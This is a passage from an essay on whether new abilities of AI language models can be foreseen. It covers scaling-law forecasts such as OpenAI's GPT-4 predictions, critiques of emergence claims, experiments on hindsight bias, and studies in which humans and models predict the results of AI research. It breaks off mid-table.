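This explains a good deal of the arithmetic evidence. Someone who had measured small models token by token, instead of recording only exact matches, would have had warning that larger models would be able to add. But it doesn't make exact answers easy to predict. A person who asks for a sum wants the right number, so the ability still has to be judged by exact match. If a forecaster expects p to be 0.95, give or take 0.04, the exact-match score could be anywhere from 39% to 90%.

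The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. A model might use the right method on 80% of problems and get every token wrong on the rest. Its average p would be 0.80, from which the formula would give 11% of problems answered correctly, but the actual figure would be 80%. To choose between these figures, a judge would need to know how the model makes its mistakes.

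Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. They found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among models that still scored at chance. They didn't think this settled the matter, because they couldn't use it to predict the size at which scores would start to rise. They also noted that abilities emerged on classification tasks, where a lack of partial credit for long answers can't explain the emergence.

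For multiple-choice tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues used a different measure, the Brier score. It adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal probability, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. Under this measure, the jumps of LaMDA, a family of Google models, disappeared. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) objects that a Brier score can improve when a model has learned nothing about the questions. Suppose a test has four options per question and each option is correct equally often. A model that is always certain of the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% has a much better score of 0.75, even though both ignore the question and would get 25% right.

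Du and colleagues trained their own series of models and plotted task scores against the loss instead of model size. They conclude, in a passage quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that abilities emerge when the loss falls to a "certain tipping point", and that this tipping point remains under continuous measures. A later survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness as contested. The disagreement is partly about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but rises steadily under a finer one.

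The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Both sides could accept this, because an ability can grow steadily and still go unpredicted if nobody is measuring the right thing. A judge needs to know whether anyone was already using a measure that would have shown the ability coming. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a measure for arithmetic about three years after GPT-3 had learned to add, so their result is a retrodiction.

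### What OpenAI forecast about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal computer code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, without looking at any partial results, using a scaling law fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The forecast was highly accurate.

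OpenAI also predicted an ability, which was writing short programs. It used HumanEval, a set of problems in the programming language Python. For each problem, the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. The formula was

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the computation used in training, and α and k are constants estimated from smaller models. To see how the formula works, suppose that a model with 1/100,000 of the final computation has a value of 3.0 on the left, which means a typical pass rate of 5%, and that a model with 1/1,000 has a value of 1.8, or 17%. A hundredfold increase in computation has multiplied the value by 0.6. A further thousandfold increase should then multiply it by about 0.46, which gives 0.84, or a typical pass rate of 43%.

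OpenAI registered its prediction before GPT-4 finished training, basing it on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. "GPT-4 Technical Report" shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

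This is strong evidence that someone with the right measurements can predict a particular ability across a large gap in computation. But the method works only if the small models already solve the problems occasionally, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI restricted the formula to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given enough attempts, so it was predicting how often GPT-4 would do something that much weaker models already did occasionally. Outsiders couldn't have made the same forecast, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training computation. They also can't verify when OpenAI registered its predictions, and OpenAI chose which ones to publish.

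OpenAI's account of its predictions covers the loss and the programming problems, but not the report's best-known result, GPT-4's score on a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%.

OpenAI's report also gives an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One such task, hindsight neglect, asks whether a person was right to take a bet. For example, someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 in return for a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The decision was bad despite the outcome. In the worked examples that come before the question, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its result. Accuracy on this task had fallen as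 models grew, and anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse than earlier models, but GPT-4 reversed it.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Researchers often measure abilities with multiple-choice tests, and scores on these tests are hard to predict even though each answer is a single letter or phrase. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why. The loss depends on the probability of the correct answer, but the test score also depends on the probabilities of the particular wrong answers that the test's writers chose.

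Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1.0% among all possible continuations, and gives the three wrong options 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%. It picks the correct option because that has the highest probability of the four. A larger model gives the correct option 3.0% but one wrong option 4.0%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the correct text.

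The team tested five families of existing models on twelve well-known benchmarks and measured how closely results on each question correlated with the computation used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the available options, that share fell to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score didn't restore it, although the 2023 paper, which has the same first author, had used that score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. A benchmark's overall score can therefore change smoothly with computation even when the results on many of its questions don't.

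In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used an earlier study's results for a series of models on 46 tasks to count how often the loss predicts task scores cleanly. After a simple transformation of the loss, the score followed a straight line on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, the score got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

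The pattern for a single task could also depend on how researchers ran the test. Lourie and colleagues compared the earlier study with another that shared ten of its tasks. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in the first study, which offered the models fewer answer choices, but followed a clean trend in the second. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second study showed no trend, but only because its models' losses were too similar.

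All of this evidence is retrospective, and the 39% comes from one collection of tasks and models. Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may improve that figure. It is still a useful warning, because a judge looking at a few small models can't be sure which kind of task they have. Averages seem easier to predict. According to Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, the study that produced the 46 tasks found clearer trends when it combined scores across dozens of benchmarks.

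### Ways around the problem

One approach is to predict a difficult score from easier ones. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected benchmark results for 77 publicly available models from 21 families. Models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, so three underlying numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. These numbers roughly represent general ability, reasoning and programming. Within each family, the general ability number rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training.

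Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these three numbers to the score on a harder task. They fitted it to 47 weaker models and checked it on 30 stronger ones. It accurately predicted scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including word unscrambling and two-digit multiplication. The curves were smooth, and the earlier graphs had looked abrupt partly because they contained so few models. In a separate test on agent tasks, which require a model to take actions over many rounds, a curve fitted to weaker models also correctly predicted GPT-4's score.

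These results are retrodictions, and the team adjusted the method after seeing the data. For the arithmetic tasks, the usual cut-off left too many near-perfect scores among the weaker models, so they lowered it to make the test harder. But they published their fitted curves in May 2024 and committed to checking them later. By September they had tested the curves on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the predictions held up well.

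This was a real forecast, but a limited one, because using the curve requires the new model's scores on standard benchmarks, and the model must exist before it can be tested. With the curve, a judge can predict that a system with certain scores in general knowledge and programming will probably manage a certain agent task. For a model that nobody has trained, the judge must first predict those scores, which adds another source of error.

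Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the hardest case, in which every available model is still at chance. They noticed that a small model which fails a task when prompted can often do better than chance after further training on examples of that task. The more examples it gets, the weaker the model can be and still succeed. They described the score as

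score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

where B is roughly the score from guessing and E is the loss at which the score begins to rise. More examples push E up towards weaker models. By measuring E for different numbers of examples, they could extend the trend back to the handful that fit in an ordinary prompt, and so estimate when a model would manage the task without special training.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula using only snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter model, then checked its predictions against the larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the real one, measured in loss, and most of the errors were well below 0.1. But 0.1 can be a wide margin, since lowering the loss from 2.18 to 2.08 takes about nine times the computation in the scaling-law example for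 C4.

They also measured how far ahead the method worked. For MMLU, it could predict the starting point from models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to pass that point. The factor was 3.9 for grade-school mathematics problems, and 2.3 and 1.9 for the other two benchmarks. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that this is far short of the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's programming forecast. However, OpenAI was predicting further improvement at something small models could already do occasionally. These two studies suggest that a judge can predict much further ahead once an ability has begun to appear than before it has.

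The four benchmark results are also retrodictions, and the team compared several versions of its formula on the same four tasks. The team made one real forecast. On APPS, a difficult programming benchmark, all three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 solved fewer than 0.2% of the problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a larger model of the same type would start to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion. Checking the forecast would require training a much larger model on the same data, and the success of other systems at programming isn't evidence for or against it.

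Newer work does not rely on a single formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a separate neural network to continue the curve of a model's scores, using its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network also worked on families of models that it had not seen in training. Again, the predictions were tested on models that already existed, and an average error can hide a failure to predict a surprising ability. A method that missed by 1 point on 65 tasks and by 66 points on the one task that showed a surprising ability would have almost the same average.

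Every method that extrapolates from computation also assumes that the new model is a larger version of the old ones. That assumption has become less safe as developers have put more effort into later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which models with similar amounts of pre-training computation performed very differently, because later training had brought out abilities in only some of them. A judge who has only the pre-training results of small models might predict the base model well but be badly wrong about the finished system. To do better, the judge would need small models that had also been through the later training, and would have to hope that its effects grow regularly with size.

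## Experiments on judging what was foreseeable

A researcher who fits a curve after the scores are in can publish the method, and others can check how much it depended on knowing the answer. Someone who watches an AI system write a good referee's report and says "I would have expected that" is also making a retrodiction, but nobody else can inspect the method. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome distorts such judgments, by asking participants to judge wars, diplomatic visits, patients and laboratory studies. None of these experiments tested judgments about AI abilities, so applying their results to AI is an inference.

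### Judging a war after learning who won

Baruch Fischhoff reported the founding experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* in 1975 (a medical journal reprinted the paper in 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. According to the passage, the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics. The older British commanders were used to fighting on plains, where their enemies ran away, and British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Like a technical explanation of an AI system, the passage described the factors involved but not the outcome.

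One group of students read only the passage. Four other groups read the same passage plus a sentence stating how the war had ended. The ending differed for each group, so three of the four endings were false. All the students then gave a probability for each of four outcomes, "in the light of the information appearing in the passage". The table shows the averages for the English-speaking students, with 20 in each group.

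| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to 171%, but the probabilities of four competing outcomes can't total more than 100%. Each group thought the passage pointed towards its own ending.

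Fischhoff repeated this experiment with other students and three other events (a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases). In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. He also converted the averages to odds. Reading that an outcome had happened multiplied its odds by about 2 on average, with a range from 1.2 to 3.5. The factor tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

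The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Hebrew-speaking students rated the importance of the fact that British officers learned caution after setbacks, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 among those who had read that the British won and 4.1 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won. A description of how developers train a language model also contains many facts, and a reader who already knows that the model can do arithmetic will probably notice that the training text contains sums.

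Fischhoff recognised that these changes can be reasonable. A judge who has seen four such wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, should think a Gurkha victory more likely in future wars after they win a fifth. Similarly, someone who hears that a language model has learned to add can learn something true about language models. People go wrong when they think they already knew what they have just learned.

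In a second experiment, 80 students read the endings but were told to answer as if they hadn't. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more, on average, than students who didn't know the ending. In a third experiment, with 94 students, those who knew an ending had to guess the answers of students who didn't. Their guesses for the reported outcome were 8.7 points too high. Someone who claims that anyone could have seen an AI ability coming may be making the same mistake, because people who know an outcome attribute their own hindsight to others.

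The results for single passages are much less reliable than the averages. In the second experiment, reading how the Gurkha passage ended had almost no effect on students' estimates for three of the four endings. Students who had read that the British won gave that ending a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% from students who had read no ending. Fischhoff attributed this to sampling error, which is plausible with groups of about 20.

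The average effect is also too small to explain the boldest claims of foresight. Suppose someone would have given an AI ability a 6% chance beforehand. The average effect doubles the odds, which raises this to 11%, and the largest effect in Fischhoff's first experiment would raise it only to 18%. To make the ability seem more likely than not, knowing the outcome would have to multiply the odds by about 16. Either many people who say "I expected this" really would have given it much more than 6%, or hindsight distorts judgments about AI more than it distorted these students' judgments about an obscure war.

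### Remembering one's own forecast

People who made a forecast might be able to judge what was foreseeable by remembering what they predicted. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) tested such memories using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible results of each, such as whether Nixon would meet Mao at least once, or whether the United States and the Soviet Union would agree on a joint space programme. They didn't know they would be asked about their answers again. Between two weeks and several months later, Fischhoff and Beyth asked them to fill in the same questionnaire with their original probabilities or, if they couldn't remember, the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

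About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two sessions were two weeks apart, and 84% when they were three to six months apart. For events they believed had not happened, 57% tended to remember giving lower probabilities than they had, which is little more than chance would produce.

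If memories of AI forecasts follow the same pattern, people will remember being more optimistic than they were. They will recall giving higher estimates than they did for abilities that arrived, but will remember their estimates for abilities that never came roughly correctly.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted a line through the typical remembered probabilities. For events the students believed had happened, it was

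remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

and for events they believed had not happened, it was

remembered probability = 7 + 0.63 × original probability

with all figures in percent. On these lines, a student who had originally said 10% would typically remember saying 58% if the event had happened and 13% if it had not. That is a far larger shift than in the Gurkha experiment, and large enough to turn a doubter into someone who remembers having expected the event. But the lines overstate the bias. Most events that happened were ones the students had thought likely, so a student who had forgotten an eccentric low estimate, and worked out a more sensible one, would also have moved up. Some of the points behind the lines rest on five or fewer judgments.

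The original forecasts were quite well calibrated except for unlikely events. Of the events students had given no chance, 10% happened, as did 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. The forecasts students remembered making contained almost none of these surprises. Students who had wrongly ruled something out therefore lost the evidence that they should be less certain next time. The same could happen to people who said a language model could never do something and then watched one do it.

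Making a forecast did not seem to stop students from misremembering it later. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students who had missed the first session what probabilities they would have given. For events that had happened, about two-thirds of them gave higher probabilities than students who had answered beforehand typically did. A forecast is useful as evidence if someone keeps a written record of it, since people's memories of their forecasts are not much better than guesses.

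Learning related facts can also distort people's memories of their own estimates. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes experiments by Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later tried to recall their estimates. Their recollections moved toward the true values even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved, so the distortion accompanied real learning. By analogy, someone who hears that a model has passed a bar exam may later remember having expected more of it in medicine than they actually did. Written histories don't necessarily correct such memories, since researchers have documented hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles too, as Meuer (2022) notes.

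### Judging the results of experiments

A new AI ability is more like the result of an experiment than the end of a war, because developers build a system under known conditions and then see what it does. In *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) used four short descriptions of scientific studies. In one, researchers inject a female rat with blood from a mother rat and see whether she behaves like a mother. In another, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical, and it becomes stronger or weaker.

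Readers in the hindsight group learned the result of the first trial. Readers in the foresight group learned only that this result was possible, and had to suppose that it had occurred. Both groups then judged how surprising the result was and how likely it was to recur if researchers repeated the study. The hindsight group found it less surprising and more likely to recur.

This design largely avoids the objection that people may have learned from the first result. A first result is a good reason to expect a second one like it, but readers in the foresight group had the same reason, because they were asked to suppose that the first result had occurred. The difference between the groups must come from how people think about a result they believe is real.

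Slovic and Fischhoff were concerned about lay people who dismiss research because its findings seem obvious. Someone who says that a study only confirmed what everyone knew may be right, but is badly placed to judge after reading the findings. The same problem applies to someone who says, after seeing the results, that a larger model was obviously going to write better code.

### How well the findings replicate

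Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated two of these experiments with many more people. They measured the effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The average d was 0.60 in their version of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people have to ignore the outcome (890 participants), and 0.40 in their version of Slovic and Fischhoff's first experiment (608 participants). If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a randomly chosen person who knows the result will give a higher answer than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

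Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, failed to reproduce Fischhoff's second experiment. They published their plan in advance and tested 431 people in Brazil, but found no significant difference between those who knew the outcome and those who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, which they had not planned to do, they found a small effect in the expected direction (d = 0.12). The replication record for Fischhoff's paper lists another failure, by Pinto in 2024, but the description of its result is almost word for word that of an early version of the Brazilian study. The two may well be the same experiment, so it would be misleading to count them as two failures against one success.

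Two meta-analyses support a real but moderate effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and judged the overall effect small. It was smaller when people were familiar with the kind of task and when they learned that something had not happened, which fits the weaker result for non-events in the Nixon study. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of about 0.4. The Brazilian result is a reason to expect the effect's size to vary with the material and the people, but one failure seems unlikely to outweigh this much evidence.

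Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings. Its summary lists clinical diagnosis, patent evaluation, legal judgments, historical analysis and safety engineering, but not AI. Patent evaluation is probably the closest parallel to the AI case. An examiner who has already read a description of the invention has to decide whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person, given what was known at the time.

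Many of the participants in these studies were students. AI specialists may be better at separating what they knew from what they later learned, though they may also have reputations to protect. In *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, Rubin quotes Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who object that scientists have taken for granted that they are biased about their own research predictions. Experiments on students therefore don't settle whether hindsight bias explains an AI researcher's claim to have expected an ability.

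### Memory, inevitability and foreseeability

"I knew it" can mean several things. Groß and Bayen (2021), in *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, distinguish three components of hindsight bias, which researchers have found can occur separately:

- Memory distortion is a shift in the forecast a person recalls. Someone who said 10% remembers saying 40%.
- An impression of inevitability is about the world. The person thinks that, given the circumstances, the outcome had to happen.
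- An impression of foreseeability is about the person. They believe that they saw the outcome coming, or could have.

Someone can think that enough data and computing power made an AI ability inevitable and still admit they had no idea it was coming. Similarly, a dam's bursting may have been inevitable but unforeseeable to someone who knew nothing about the water level. An argument that training was bound to produce an ability therefore doesn't show that a person who heard about the training would have expected it.

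The components also respond differently to what people want to believe. Groß and Bayen cite a study in which people who lost money on a risky share purchase in an invented scenario rated the loss as less foreseeable afterward than before. Saying "I couldn't have known" relieves them of blame. In another study, people who had missed an attractive deal came to see missing it as more inevitable. Researchers also found that workers who had lost their jobs showed less hindsight bias about the layoffs than colleagues who had kept theirs.

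People who said publicly that an AI system would never do something might have a similar motive to call its success unforeseeable, and people who promised that it would succeed have the opposite motive. But Groß and Bayen describe the evidence on such motives as mixed, and much of it comes from imagined situations, so a motive alone doesn't justify dismissing a person's claim.

Surprise can weaken hindsight bias or reverse it. People tend to see an outcome as less foreseeable when it surprises them, and Ofir and Mazursky (1997) found that a sufficiently surprising outcome can seem less likely in hindsight than it did in foresight. Something similar may have happened in the Nixon study. In one class, about 60% of the students remembered assigning higher probabilities to events that did not happen than they had actually assigned. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that these students may have remembered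 being surprised at how little the trips had produced, and raised their recalled estimates accordingly.

This seems to conflict with Fischhoff's finding that unlikely outcomes produced larger increases in the odds, but an outcome can be improbable without astonishing anyone. A student who reads that the Gurkhas won can quickly find reasons in the passage, whereas Cochrane could not see how "predict the next word" led to the report he received. His astonishment might have made him underestimate how likely he would have judged the ability to be the day before. People who feel that an ability was impossible to foresee are no better at knowing what they would have thought beforehand than people who feel that it was obvious.

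### What an explanation adds

People usually learn about an AI ability together with an explanation for it, for example that the model had read millions of similar documents. Several experiments suggest that an explanation itself makes an outcome seem more obvious. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study by Wong (1995) in which people read about twelve studies of teaching methods. Some read the actual results and others read the opposite results, either with or without an explanation. Explanations made the results seem more obvious. Some of those results were the reverse of what the studies had found, so a plausible explanation is evidently weak evidence that one could have predicted the truth.

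Explanations from someone else may have a particularly strong effect. Maguire and colleagues (2011) asked people about surprising events, such as a person oversleeping on the day of an important meeting. Those who read that a power cut had stopped the alarm clock found the event less surprising than did those who had to think of a reason themselves.

People can also keep believing a conclusion after the evidence for it has been discredited. Anderson and colleagues (1980) gave people data suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. After explaining the data, people still believed the conclusion even when they learned that the data were fake.

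Lee Ross and colleagues (1977) gave people the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain some later event in a patient's life, such as a suicide. Explaining the event made people think it more likely, even if they knew from the start that it was hypothetical. Derek Koehler, who reviewed such experiments in 1991, suggested that to explain how something could be true, people temporarily treat it as true. This affects which facts come to mind and how people interpret them, and afterward they find it hard to give the alternatives equal attention.

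Trying to explain how something works also tends to show people that they understand it less well than they thought. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write a detailed, step-by-step account of how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to do so. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found that it was stronger for mechanisms than for simple facts or for procedures such as baking a cake.

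Many people can describe in a sentence how a language model works. Someone who says that its training made an ability obvious could try writing down the steps from the training to the ability. This can be done for multiplication, at least in outline, because each partial method lowers the loss. For the comment on the central argument of Cochrane's booklet, few people could say more than that the training text contained many arguments. If they can't fill in the steps, they may think the ability follows from the training mainly because they know it appeared.

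Together, these studies suggest that it is a bad idea to run the test by hearing the explanation after the ability has appeared and asking oneself whether it would have been convincing beforehand. Even an honest and careful person already knows which parts of the explanation turned out to matter, and working through them as the causes of a known result makes that result seem even more likely.

The explanation effect can also mislead people before the outcome is known. Ross and colleagues' result implies that a sceptic who has often explained why a text predictor could never do mathematics will think failure more likely just from having explained it. An enthusiast who has often explained how prediction leads to understanding will likewise think success more likely. For the same reason, the explanation given to a judge in the test should not be written with the ability in mind. Someone who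 knows the outcome will be tempted to dwell on the referee's reports in the training data, which would invite the judge to explain a success.

Munnich and colleagues failed to find most of these effects in two experiments, the first with 112 online workers and the second with 166 psychology students. Participants read descriptions of four studies, such as one on whether early exposure to television is associated with delayed language. Some learned only the design, some also learned the result, and some learned the result and an explanation of it. Neither the result nor the explanation reliably made it harder to think of an alternative. Among the online workers, those who didn't know the results were the most surprised for all four studies, but the difference was clearly significant for only one. Among the students, surprise did not differ reliably between the groups.

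Two features of the design could have hidden an effect. Just before giving the ratings, every participant had to explain how the study could have come out differently. Munnich and colleagues point out that this may have removed the bias. Participants who had not learned the result also had to explain why it might occur. If explaining a hypothetical outcome makes it seem more likely, this would have moved their answers toward those of people who knew the result. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against an explanation effect, but they show that it doesn't appear under all conditions.

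### Ways to reduce the bias

Fischhoff writes in a retrospective that warning people about hindsight bias has "no discernible effect", but that helping them reconstruct their past perspective might work.

The best-known way to reduce hindsight bias is to consider the opposite. Slovic and Fischhoff found that the bias shrank but did not disappear when readers had to explain how a study could have turned out differently. For an AI ability, this would mean asking someone who knows the system succeeded to explain why the same training might have produced one that failed.

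Asking people for many thoughts about how an event could have ended differently can make a different ending seem less likely to them. Sanna and colleagues (2002), whose study Munnich and colleagues describe, asked people for thoughts about a different ending to the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to produce two thoughts considered that ending more likely, but those who had to produce ten considered it less likely. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the ending was implausible. Someone who tries very hard to imagine how GPT-3 might have failed to learn addition could therefore end up more convinced that it was bound to succeed.

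Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, asked participants to judge the same result twice, once knowing it and once not. They used Slovic and Fischhoff's four studies, each with two possible results, and explained hindsight bias to their 90 participants beforehand. For one study, participants judged the result before learning it, then judged it again afterward as if they did not know it. For another study, they first read the result and judged it as if they did not know it, then answered the question again with the result left out.

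| Order of the two questions | First answer | Second answer, minutes later | Answer two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result hidden, then shown | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| Result shown, then hidden | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

The figures are average probabilities for the actual result, and 64 of the participants returned after two weeks. The first answers show the usual hindsight bias between people who know a result and people who don't (d = 0.36). The first row shows it within the same people (d = 0.52). But in the second row, leaving the result out of the question lowered the average by nearly 10 points, to almost exactly the level of people who had never seen it. Salmen and colleagues conclude that people can set an outcome aside when the wording of a question makes clear that they should.

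Making an honest forecast first did not keep later judgments honest for the participants in the first row, who raised their estimates by 13 points when they saw the result only minutes afterward. Two weeks later, without the result in front of them, they gave about the same inflated estimate. Those who had finished with the result hidden gave a lower one (d = 0.34 for the difference between the two orders), so the last answer people gave apparently shaped what they believed later.

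Confidence in one's memory was no safeguard either. At the second session, participants gave the actual result an average of 43% in studies they had not seen before. The figure was 11 points higher in studies they recognised, and 25 points higher when they said they remembered their earlier answers exactly. They made that claim only 36 times, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the participants who lowered their answers had really recovered an earlier point of view. There were two possible results and the average forecast was close to 50%, so anyone who ignored all the information and answered 50% would have produced the same figure. There is no such neutral answer for an AI ability, because a person who sets aside the outcome still has to decide whether the chance was 2%, 6% or 40%. Blind prediction is more dependable because the judge doesn't know the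 outcome.

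## Experiments that describe a study and hide its result

AI research suits blind prediction because a proposed change to a training method is already a kind of technical explanation, and researchers can often test it within hours or weeks. Several teams have described an AI study to people or language models, hidden the result and asked them to predict it. The teams mostly ask how well a method will work, which is a slightly different question from whether a new model will gain an ability. But their results show how much a competent judge can work out from a technical description alone.

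### Choosing the better of two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers for *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. For instance, both ideas in a pair might be ways to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A judge reads the research goal, the benchmarks and a detailed summary of each idea, then predicts which idea did better on more of the benchmarks.

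The team recruited 25 researchers who work on language models and gave them 45 pairs in their own specialities. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), no better than chance. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen after seeing the scores, raised accuracy to 60%. With so few pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be from about 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill, but probably not much.

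Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, which is weak evidence of a shared understanding of the field. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

Language models did no better at first. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 51.9% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Wen and colleagues then trained it further on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search earlier papers, and its accuracy rose to 77%. On the experts' 45 pairs it scored 64.4%, getting seven more pairs right than the experts' majority answer.

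The first figure may understate GPT-4.1's ability. The team asked it about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. A model that answered consistently on 70% of the pairs, and was right on 74% of those, would score 52%. The experts answered each question only once, so inconsistent answers could not lower their score in this way.

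A model can also score well because it has already read the results. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training text ended in June 2024, and limited the search tool to papers from before that date. They also tested whether the system relied on superficial clues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the summaries of losing ideas did not mislead the system. Its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, but somewhat lower when the simpler idea had won. The team acknowledges that the system could be relying on a superficial clue they did not test.

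Their strictest check used 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours per idea carrying them out. The system got 21 of the 33 right (63.6%). This is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

If the 77% figure is sound, the descriptions and the earlier literature contained enough information to predict results well above chance, although specialists with nine minutes per pair could not find it. An expert panel's failure to predict an AI result therefore shows that similar experts did not expect it, but someone with a better method might have.

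### Predicting how far a score will move

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked for a numerical prediction instead of a choice. They used eight past machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, including identifying dog breeds, spotting toxic comments and predicting taxi fares. For each task, they started with a working program that scored near the middle of the public leaderboard. Three language models then proposed changes, wrote the code and ran it. In one case, Claude Fable 5.1 suggested adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions, which lowered the program's loss from 0.432 to 0.361.

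Each of the three models proposed 12 changes per task, making 288 in all, of which 269 were usable. The team asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, so a judge who expected every idea to work would have done badly. The changes meant to worsen the score still had to be ones a competent researcher might suggest in good faith.

Five models acted as judges. Each received the task, the complete program, its current score, the proposed change and the code for it, and predicted the new score. To compare tasks, Bansal and colleagues divided every score change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual score changes on that task. They fitted a line relating each model's predicted score changes to the actual ones. R² is the share of the variation that this line accounts for, and the slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, when the actual change is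 1σ larger.

| Judge | R² | Slope | Direction correct | Average actual rise for each 1σ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
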